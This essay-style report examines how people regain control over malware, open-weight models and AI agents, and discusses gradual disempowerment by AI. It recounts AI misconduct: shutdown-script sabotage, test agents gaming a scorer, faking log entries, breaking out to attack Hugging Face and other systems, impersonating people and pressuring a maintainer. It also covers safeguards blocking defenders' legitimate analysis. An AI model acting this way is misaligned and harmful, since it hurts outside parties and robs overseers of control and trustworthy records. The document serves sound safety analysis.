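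Mozi, a program that infects home routers and video recorders, has stayed close to the model's steady state. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced Mozi with a program designed to shut it down. *MoZombie*, a study by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, similar to estimates from 2019 and 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than 11 hours. Mozi survives because it keeps finding unpatched devices, even though nobody appears to have changed its code or instructions during the study.

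### Removing malware from other people's computers

If the authorities can take over the channel that commands a malicious program, they may be able to remove the program without waiting for the computers' owners to act. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by hackers working for the Chinese government, from about 4,258 American computers, most of whose owners did not know it was there.

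A French security company, Sekoia, had found the server that controlled this version of PlugX in September 2023. French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX contained a command to delete itself, and unlike Conficker, it accepted commands from whoever controlled the server. The FBI first tested that the command did not affect other files, then obtained nine court warrants, and afterwards asked internet providers to notify the owners of infected computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that disinfection in 10 countries targeted 5,539 network addresses.

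Deleting PlugX did not protect the computers from reinfection. In 2024, US officials went further against Moobot, a program on home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. According to the Justice Department, they deleted the malicious files and also changed the routers' settings to block remote access, which owners could reverse.

Such operations let a government alter private property before the owner knows, and a faulty command would fail on thousands of machines at once. Court warrants and testing reduce these risks. The method also depends on luck, since PlugX's commands could have been protected as Conficker's were.

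### AI models that anyone can download

Hardly anyone wants to keep a computer worm, but people download open-weight models because they find them useful, so the clean-up rate for these models is close to zero. Better models replace older ones in everyday use, but old copies saved on a disk still work.

In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to an AI model called LLaMA. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate. Meta chose to release the weights of many later models.

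A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has much more control over it:

| What the developer wants to do | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a flaw | Change the model for all users at once | Publish a new version, which users can ignore |
| See how people use it | Monitor requests | Rely on outside reports and attempts to trace copies |
| Stop someone from misusing it | Close the account | Take legal action, if it can identify the person |
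| Withdraw it | Switch it off | Ask websites to remove it, while existing copies keep working |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that removing a model from websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub significantly hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can get a copy elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer's best opportunities to prevent misuse therefore come before full release. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, which can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as safeguards added later. It can also test how the model behaves after being deliberately retrained for harm, or release it to gradually larger groups.

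Supporters of openness point out that independent researchers can examine an open-weight model and may find flaws its developer missed. Companies and universities that could never afford to train a large model can adapt one, for instance to a language with few speakers, and so compete with the largest developers. Hospitals and law firms can run it on their own computers without sending confidential records to anyone. Users also depend less on the developer, which cannot take away a model they have downloaded. By contrast, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who relied on it could only complain until the company restored it for paying customers.

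The argument against release is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. In Collingridge's terms, release is an inflexible decision. It is also hard to get right, because the developer has to judge what anyone who might ever modify the model could do with it.

Some researchers reply that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to the risk from models and tools already available. They call this added risk *marginal risk*. The test is sensible for a single release but can mislead when applied to many. If ten successive releases each raised the total risk by 5 per cent, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63 per cent.

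Open release is easiest to defend for models that could do little harm even without safeguards. For more capable models, the argument depends partly on what other developers do, since withholding a model achieves little if a competitor releases an equally capable one. Withholding can still give defenders time to prepare.

In the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the gap has not changed, the best downloadable models of December 2026 match closed models released between late 2025 and September 2026. By July, new closed models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. By the same estimate, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by the middle of 2027.

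### Whether AI agents can copy themselves

An open-weight model spreads because people copy it. An AI agent that could copy itself and keep the copies running would be as useful as an open-weight model and as persistent as a computer worm.

Evaluators test parts of this ability separately, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy. The International AI Safety Report says that OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks varied more. Models at the time could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. In at least one laboratory experiment, a model copied files to a new server after researchers had told it that the files were its own code and weights. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that a large gap remained between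 such demonstrations and an agent that could persist when people tried to shut it down.

These results are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. When Anthropic released the newer of the two models, the length of the tasks that agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, agents would be able to complete tasks about eight times as long by December 2026. An agent built on an open-weight model also does not have to steal its own weights. However, the tests measure ability, and an agent that can copy itself would not necessarily do so.

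An agent would differ from a worm in ways that affect both rates in the model. Slammer could run on any vulnerable database server, but a large AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips, so far fewer machines could host it, and their owners would be more likely to notice. But Slammer always used the same flaw, so one patch made a machine immune. An agent that could find new flaws might keep spreading after people had patched the old ones, much as Conficker's author added new ways to spread. Nobody knows whether people could remove such an agent faster than it spread.

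### What people can regain while copies survive

People can stop the harm without finding every copy by cutting the copies off from something they depend on. Conficker could not receive commands through the addresses the group had blocked. An open-weight model works without instructions from its developer, so people have to protect its possible targets, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. People can also restore services, as when networks recovered after operators filtered out Slammer's traffic. Most computers infected with Conficker kept working.

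Defenders usually cannot delete every copy of a harmful program, but protecting the systems it attacks can work nearly as well. A surviving copy of the Slammer worm cannot infect a patched server. No equivalent patch protects against an open-weight model, because people can misuse it in many different ways.

Once software has been copied, people regain only part of their ability to change course. A government can require tests before the next release, and a developer can stop publishing weights, but neither can recall a model that people downloaded last year. Blockchain programs that have no operator present the same difficulty. Unless people shut down computers on a very large scale, they have to plan around the copies. The Conficker Working Group, for example, could improve how it blocked the addresses the worm might contact the next day, but it could not safely stop blocking such addresses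 while millions of computers were still infected.

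## AI systems that resist being corrected or stopped

The Conficker worm became harder to remove because its author watched what the defenders did and rewrote it in response. An AI agent might be able to adapt without a human's help, by detecting attempts to stop it and changing its behaviour to prevent them.

An AI system that resists being corrected or stopped makes recovery harder in two ways. Defenders can measure how fast an ordinary worm spreads and plan the clean-up accordingly, but that measurement is no longer useful if the program changes once the clean-up begins. Defenders also need accurate records to find out what went wrong, but an agent may be able to alter its records or behave well only during tests. Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

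### Why a system might avoid being shut down

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it, even if nobody had given them a wish to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this in 2012 into a broader claim, *instrumental convergence*. It holds that systems with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same few means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A "goal" here is only the outcome that a system's choices tend to produce, so the argument does not depend on whether the system has feelings. It runs as follows:

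1. A system chooses its actions by how much it expects them to advance its goal.
2. It can usually do more for that goal while it is running.
3. A shutdown ends its contribution, and retraining may leave it working towards something else.
4. For most goals, shutdown and retraining are therefore worse, by the system's own standard, than carrying on.
5. If the system can prevent them at a low enough cost, it will.

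Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

A system has the strongest incentive to resist being stopped when people are most likely to stop it. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to a system, the operator is 10 per cent likely to interrupt it, and an attempt to disable the off switch would work half the time. The attempt is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so the system will leave the switch alone if trying would lose it more than 5, including any penalty for being caught. If the operator is 90 per cent likely to interrupt, the attempt is worth 45.

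Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the fourth step in 2021. In a simple case, a machine can either switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states has a random reward, there is a three-in-four chance that reaching the best one requires staying on. That chance grows as staying on keeps more options open.

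The argument applies only if the system plans ahead, would be shut down before reaching its goal, and can foresee the shutdown and act to avoid it. A chess program plans towards a goal, but its model of the world contains only the board, so it cannot plan to protect its power supply. An AI agent that can read its instructions and change files on the computer it runs on may meet all these conditions.

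Critics object that Turner's result counts goals as if developers picked them at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in 2024 that the same kind of counting would predict that most trained neural networks fail on new data, since most of the possible networks that fit a given set of training data would fail on new data. Trained networks usually do well because training favours some solutions over others. Turner has himself warned against applying the theorem to trained models. The objection is a good one against claims about how likely resistance is, but a system that does pursue a task and would fail if interrupted still has an incentive to resist interruption.

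Developers could also try to build a system that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, an approach Nate Soares and colleagues examined in 2015. Such a system has no reason to prevent the switch's use, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to include one in any new program it writes.

Experiments give some support to a modest version of the argument. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it had finished. The model disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on a Gemini model. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems,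 which suggests that the model was trying to complete its task under conflicting instructions rather than acting on a general drive to survive. Palisade later found other models that interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell asked in 2016 when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They modelled a machine that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then allows the action or switches the machine off.

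Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The person's error rate, *e*, is the chance that they block a good action or allow a bad one.

| The machine's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
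| Defer to a judge with error rate *e* | 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) | 6 − 10*e* |

A perfect judge raises the expected value from 2 to 6 by blocking the bad actions. If the judge errs with probability *e*, the expected value of deferring is 6 − 10*e*, so the machine gains from deferring only if *e* is below 0.4.

The limit is 0.4 because that is the probability that the action is bad. If the machine thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is more than one half, it defers only while the person's error rate, *e*, is less than 1 − *p*. That is, it defers only while it considers the person less likely to be wrong than itself. A machine that is 99 per cent sure will ignore anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions.

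Acting without deferring to a person is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified, but an off switch matters most when the machine is confident and wrong. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the person wants it, −10 if they don't, and 0 if they stop it. The machine believes the probability that the person wants it is 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the person makes the wrong decision about whether to stop it 10 per cent of the time. Deferring would yield 5 on average, but the machine acts at once and gets an average of 2. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with mistaken beliefs about what people want can ignore shutdown commands in this way.

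The game also leaves out the delay and effort of asking a person. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worthwhile only while these reduce the payoff by less than 3. A program that trades thousands of times a second would lose most of its value by waiting for a person, so its designers would need a circuit breaker instead. A real system could also influence the person's judgement, by persuasion or by hiding relevant facts, which the machine in the game cannot do.

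The most important assumption is that the machine already tries to do what is best for the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Developers train agents partly by rewarding high scores on tasks, and an agent that pursues the score itself gains nothing from deferring to someone who would lower it.

### What mathematics rules out

Developers would not have to rely on a machine's cooperation if they could check beforehand that it was harmless. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no general procedure can do this for every program. Their proof works by contradiction:

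1. Suppose a procedure exists that can examine any program and its input and always answer correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T that does no harm while it runs. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if and only if T finishes.
4. By examining the new program, the procedure would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
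5. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but the paper's title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, overstates the result. Engineers can avoid having to judge every possible program by building only programs they know how to check and refusing to run any for which the check gives no answer. The same kind of proof applies to almost any question about what software will do, yet engineers have proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires. A time limit also helps. It may be undecidable whether a program ever does harm, but anyone who can simulate an hour of its operation perfectly can determine whether it does harm in that hour.

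In practice, developers cannot check large AI models this way because they have no precise specification of "harm", no perfect simulation of the world and no method for proving how a network with hundreds of billions of parameters will behave. These obstacles are serious, but research could reduce them, whereas it could not overcome a limit set by Turing's theorem.

### What AI agents did in 2026

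Without such proofs, developers test how their models behave. In 2026, testers lost control of some of these tests. Most of those measured hacking ability, for which the testers had turned off safeguards that released models have.

| Incident | Who noticed | How long it took | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days for Hugging Face and nine for OpenAI | Many agents stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest | Keys that other agents used to get back into OpenAI's systems |
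| Claude models enter outside systems in four cases | Anthropic, by searching old records | Up to about seven months | The runs ended, in one case because the model stopped its attack | Stolen credentials, and harmful code that had run on 15 outside systems |
| Agents target real people during a UK government test | The testers' security staff | Up to three days | Staff ended all runs within about an hour of the alert | Fake accounts and files, which GitHub helped to remove |
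| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | Anthropic | 81 days until it told the police | The agent finished its task | The tip, marked as spam |

**The Hugging Face attack.** OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in isolated environments to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

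The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to an earlier run of the same test. They decided they did not need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They took it offline, replaced it and changed the access rules, then resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model trained while the earlier message board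 existed. If the model had learned in training to look for such a channel, replacing the service could not have removed the cause.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, but did not know who was behind it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers. It then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

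The attack had already weakened when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment the day before. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, so luck may have limited the damage.

On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. That activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack on 20 July. Responders stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. By the four tests of regained control, OpenAI had stopped the harm on 5 July without removing its cause, and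 had to start again two weeks later.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving Claude models within about a day, the earliest from April. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

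In the case that worried Anthropic most, its Mythos 5 model published harmful code in a public software library. The library's own security system removed the code after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

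In a test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and created fake people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

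Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran, so it was AISI's security staff who noticed unusual data leaving their network. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the hacking tests had this lack of monitoring in common. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

The smallest incident happened outside a hacking test. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website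 received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Nobody had to regain control of the agent, because it had finished long before. But for almost three months, the police could not have known that the tip came from a machine.

### Recklessness and resistance

An agent is reckless if it pursues its task without enough regard for the harm it may do. It resists control if it acts against the people or mechanisms that could correct or stop it. The difference matters for recovery because people can stop a reckless agent by ending its run, but trying to stop a resisting agent may provoke it into doing something else.

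Anthropic classifies its four incidents as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to evade oversight. To test this, researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the information they received. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when given clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 was harder to correct, since hints that its surroundings were real made little difference and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its original attack on its own after concluding that the target was real, but continued in most of the reruns.

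Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its models do not resist control. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it withdrew that view in September after more analysis. METR is now investigating the cases independently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding of biased reasoning. In simulated versions of the UK test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

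Biased reasoning can also weaken oversight without intent to deceive. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to resistance. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but people would rely on the same records to find out what had happened. When Hugging Face revoked its keys, the agents whose reactions the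 investigators quote did not resist. One decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told the others that its key no longer worked.

The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential material from their account. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

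Some agents have tried to get around checks by people other than their operators. During the UK test, when someone publicly questioned the agent's harmful code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic (2026) describes another case, in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

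The 2026 incidents don't show what an agent does when it knows its operator is about to shut it down. AISI ended its runs abruptly, and the agents that stopped together on 12 July had no apparent warning. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument therefore remains largely untested outside experiments like Palisade's. But the incidents do show that an agent doesn't need long-term goals to break through restrictions that keep it from finishing a short task, and an off switch can be one of those restrictions.

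Developers can change this behaviour to some extent. When Anthropic recreated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not clearly do so more often. It concluded that training methods have a large influence. If so, more capable models will not necessarily cheat more, although they can do more damage when they do.

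### How likely experts think a severe loss of control is

Expert estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. In 2023 AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent. Another group, asked about AI causing such an outcome for any reason, gave a median of 5 per cent. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, so the answers depend heavily on how the question directs people's attention.

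The answers also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups debated for months and barely changed their minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among those who rate the risk highest. They argue that developers cannot choose what a trained model will end up pursuing, and that a system more capable than its makers would have to be safe the first time, because people would get no second attempt. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He points out that there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

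Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers the risk negligible. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build systems whose objectives keep them under control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rely on familiar safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of catastrophe well enough to base policy on it.

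The incidents of 2026 have not settled the disagreement. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears that it may be the last. The programmer Simon Willison was less surprised by the UK case, noting that AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that would normally block hacking. He is right that this made attacks more likely, but a criminal could set up an open-weight model in the same way.

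The incidents weaken LeCun's argument, because agents broke into other people's systems without any desire to dominate. They partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because familiar measures such as revoking keys and reviewing code stopped agents. But two of the organisations that ran the tests had failed to apply equally familiar measures, such as monitoring the tests as they ran. The incidents provide little evidence about the situation that most worries Yudkowsky, Soares and Hinton, in which an AI is more capable than everyone trying to stop it, because these agents were far less capable than that.

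Researchers also have no accepted way to calculate the risk. Engineers usually break an accident down into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method fails for loss of control over AI because researchers have no agreed list of steps, no past catastrophe to learn from, and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. The paper instead examines who is responsible for each safeguard under the rules that AI developers publish and the laws that apply to them. It finds that someone has the authority to expand a model's use inside the company before an audit, but nobody has matching authority to reduce it.

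## The gradual transfer of decisions to AI

When an organization can expand its use of AI more easily than cut back, decisions may pass from people to AI systems even if no system resists human control. For example, a manager might accept an AI forecast because it is usually better than her own, and a ministry might have AI systems draft its rules because they work faster than its lawyers. Each choice may be sensible, and at first people could reverse any of them, but some researchers fear that together these choices will lead to an irreversible loss of control.

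Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on.
2. This need gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
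3. AI systems may come to do most of this work better and more cheaply than people.
4. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles will then fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones will replace them.
5. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them.
6. The changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, until people have too little influence left to reverse them.

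### How the three changes work

Most people live on wages. If AI systems do most of the work, wages fall, and companies earn more by supplying other companies and governments than by supplying households. People's choices as customers then have less effect on what the economy produces.

States may change in a similar way. A government that taxes wages needs a healthy, educated population that is willing to pay. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less, and many give them little say. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies, and uses AI systems for policing and administration, could need its citizens just as little. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so new revenue does not always destroy institutions that already work.

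The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out, because a society needed its members alive and productive. If AI systems produce most of the wealth and much of the writing, music and conversation, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the overall argument but thinks this is a very good point.

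Each change can speed up the others. Companies that profit from AI can pay for political campaigns, new laws can make it easier to replace workers, and AI-written media can make the process seem normal.

None of this requires an AI system to rebel. A tax agency's system could collect taxes exactly as the agency wants while the agency listens to taxpayers less and less. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Chin and colleagues make the related point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

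Control can also pass to AI systems in private life, through advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning its answers. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of bad advice a year. A careful user who rejects 90 of them acts on 10. If the same user later rejects only 10, they act on 90, although the advice is no worse. A safety check at launch would miss this, because the user became less cautious afterwards.

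### Why people might be unable to reverse it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of restoring it. Keeping formal authority would not prevent this, since people could still hold elections that no longer affect much.

Kulveit and colleagues think this condition could be met because people would need money, political power or the ability to withhold their work to reverse the process, and they would have lost these. A country that tried to reverse it alone would also fall behind the others. After years of AI-made culture, fewer people might even want to reverse it, an example of what Winner called reverse adaptation.

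Monarchy offers a historical comparison. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asked how kings who nominally own everything end up as figureheads with little room to manoeuvre. No British monarch since 1708 has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament, though the formal power to do so still exists. But British kings also lost power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after an invasion that many leading politicians supported. The comparison supports the claim that formal authority can outlast real influence, but it is weaker evidence that people would give up their influence without noticing.

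### Whether ownership, votes and advice would protect people

Critics reply that people would still own property. Someone who loses a job to AI could live on income from shares in the companies that use it, or on government payments funded by taxing those companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of legal corporation for AI agents, suggests directing such payments to people who lose their jobs. It adds that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

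These protections depend on the state. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing property rights. Regulation has a similar weakness. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that it is circular to steer AI agents through rules and institutions that AI agents build and run. A parliament that relies on AI systems to draft a law, explain it and report whether it works would need an independent way to check those systems.

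Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of the argument depend either on AI systems that do not do what people want or on a few people taking power from everyone else. If AI systems were reliably aligned with their users, leaders could ask them where current policies would lead and change those policies in time. He finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies could lose power to systems that obey them.

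In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit imagines that everyone has a personal AI adviser. He accepts that these would help, but expects companies and governments to have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face a better legal team, but the company's lawyers are still human. If both sides use AI, the company can pay for far more computing power. Its systems can also share information and work towards one aim, while millions of personal advisers serve people who want different things. He concludes that people also need something like a state that works to empower its citizens.

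That answer is convincing about ordinary people but less so about leaders, who would have the best advisers. If leaders keep control while everyone else loses it, the result is the concentration of power that Davidson describes. Whether leaders or nobody has control may not matter much to most people, but it matters for recovery, because people can remove a small ruling group, whereas it is hard to know whom to remove when nobody is directing the institutions. Kulveit's solution also depends on the kind of institution that he argues will stop serving people, so citizens would have to secure that solution while governments still need them.

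### A model of human leverage

Some people hope that humans and AI systems will remain useful to each other, as trading partners are. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a model in which people and AI systems bargain over a fixed stock of resources.

AI makes resources more productive, so people can do as well as before with a smaller share. If each unit becomes four times as productive when people use it, they need just over a quarter of the resources to be better off than before AI. If the AI places no value on people's welfare and could produce a fraction θ of its full output without their help, it gains from cooperating only if it gives up less than 1 − θ of the resources.

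- If θ = 0.6, the AI gains from any agreement that gives people less than 40 per cent. Any share between 25 and 40 per cent leaves both sides better off.
- If θ = 0.8, the limit is 20 per cent. No agreement can leave people better off than before and still benefit the AI.

This calculation assumes that people can keep supplying their labour with a quarter of the resources or less. It also shows only whether a good agreement exists, and the AI may have enough bargaining power to get one that is worse for people. People who would lose heavily in a conflict may accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them poorer than they were before AI.

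People could also keep some leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI. But if the AI becomes ten times as productive, the same loss is only a tenth as large relative to its output. Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI is aligned with them. Mohseni adds that where AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises those variants, for example by withdrawing them from use.

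The model explains why good terms today don't guarantee good terms later, but it assumes that AI will depend on people less over time. If new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing, people may keep their leverage. And if AI systems remain tools, the negotiation is with the people who control them.

### Whether people would object in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out politics, include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps even before the technology arrived. The process could then stop, reverse or take different forms in different countries.

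History supports Jedlička's objection. The British Factory Acts, for example, followed decades of campaigning. But Parliament passed them when factories still needed workers and the army still needed recruits. People can refuse to cooperate while institutions depend on them, but may later be able only to protest. Winner's account of the Skolt herders also suggests that those who lose most may not recognise the threat until the change is well advanced. Jedlička's objection therefore makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it does not show that opposition would come early enough.

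### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

Timing also matters for a single institution. In a hypothetical example, a government agency uses an AI system to decide benefit claims, and continuing to use it would cause an expected $10 million in harm from wrong decisions. In the first year, stopping would cost $2 million, because the staff who used to decide the claims still work there. By the fifth year, they have left and nobody has updated the manual procedures. Stopping would then cost $12 million, more than the expected harm from continuing, because the agency would have to hire and train new staff while claims piled up.

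| | Year one | Year five | Year five, if the agency has kept a trained team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from continuing | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of stopping | $2 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| Net gain from stopping | $8 million | −$2 million | $8 million |

The system is equally harmful in both years, but by year five stopping it costs more than it saves. A sensible manager would therefore leave it running, even though the loss of control could still be reversed.

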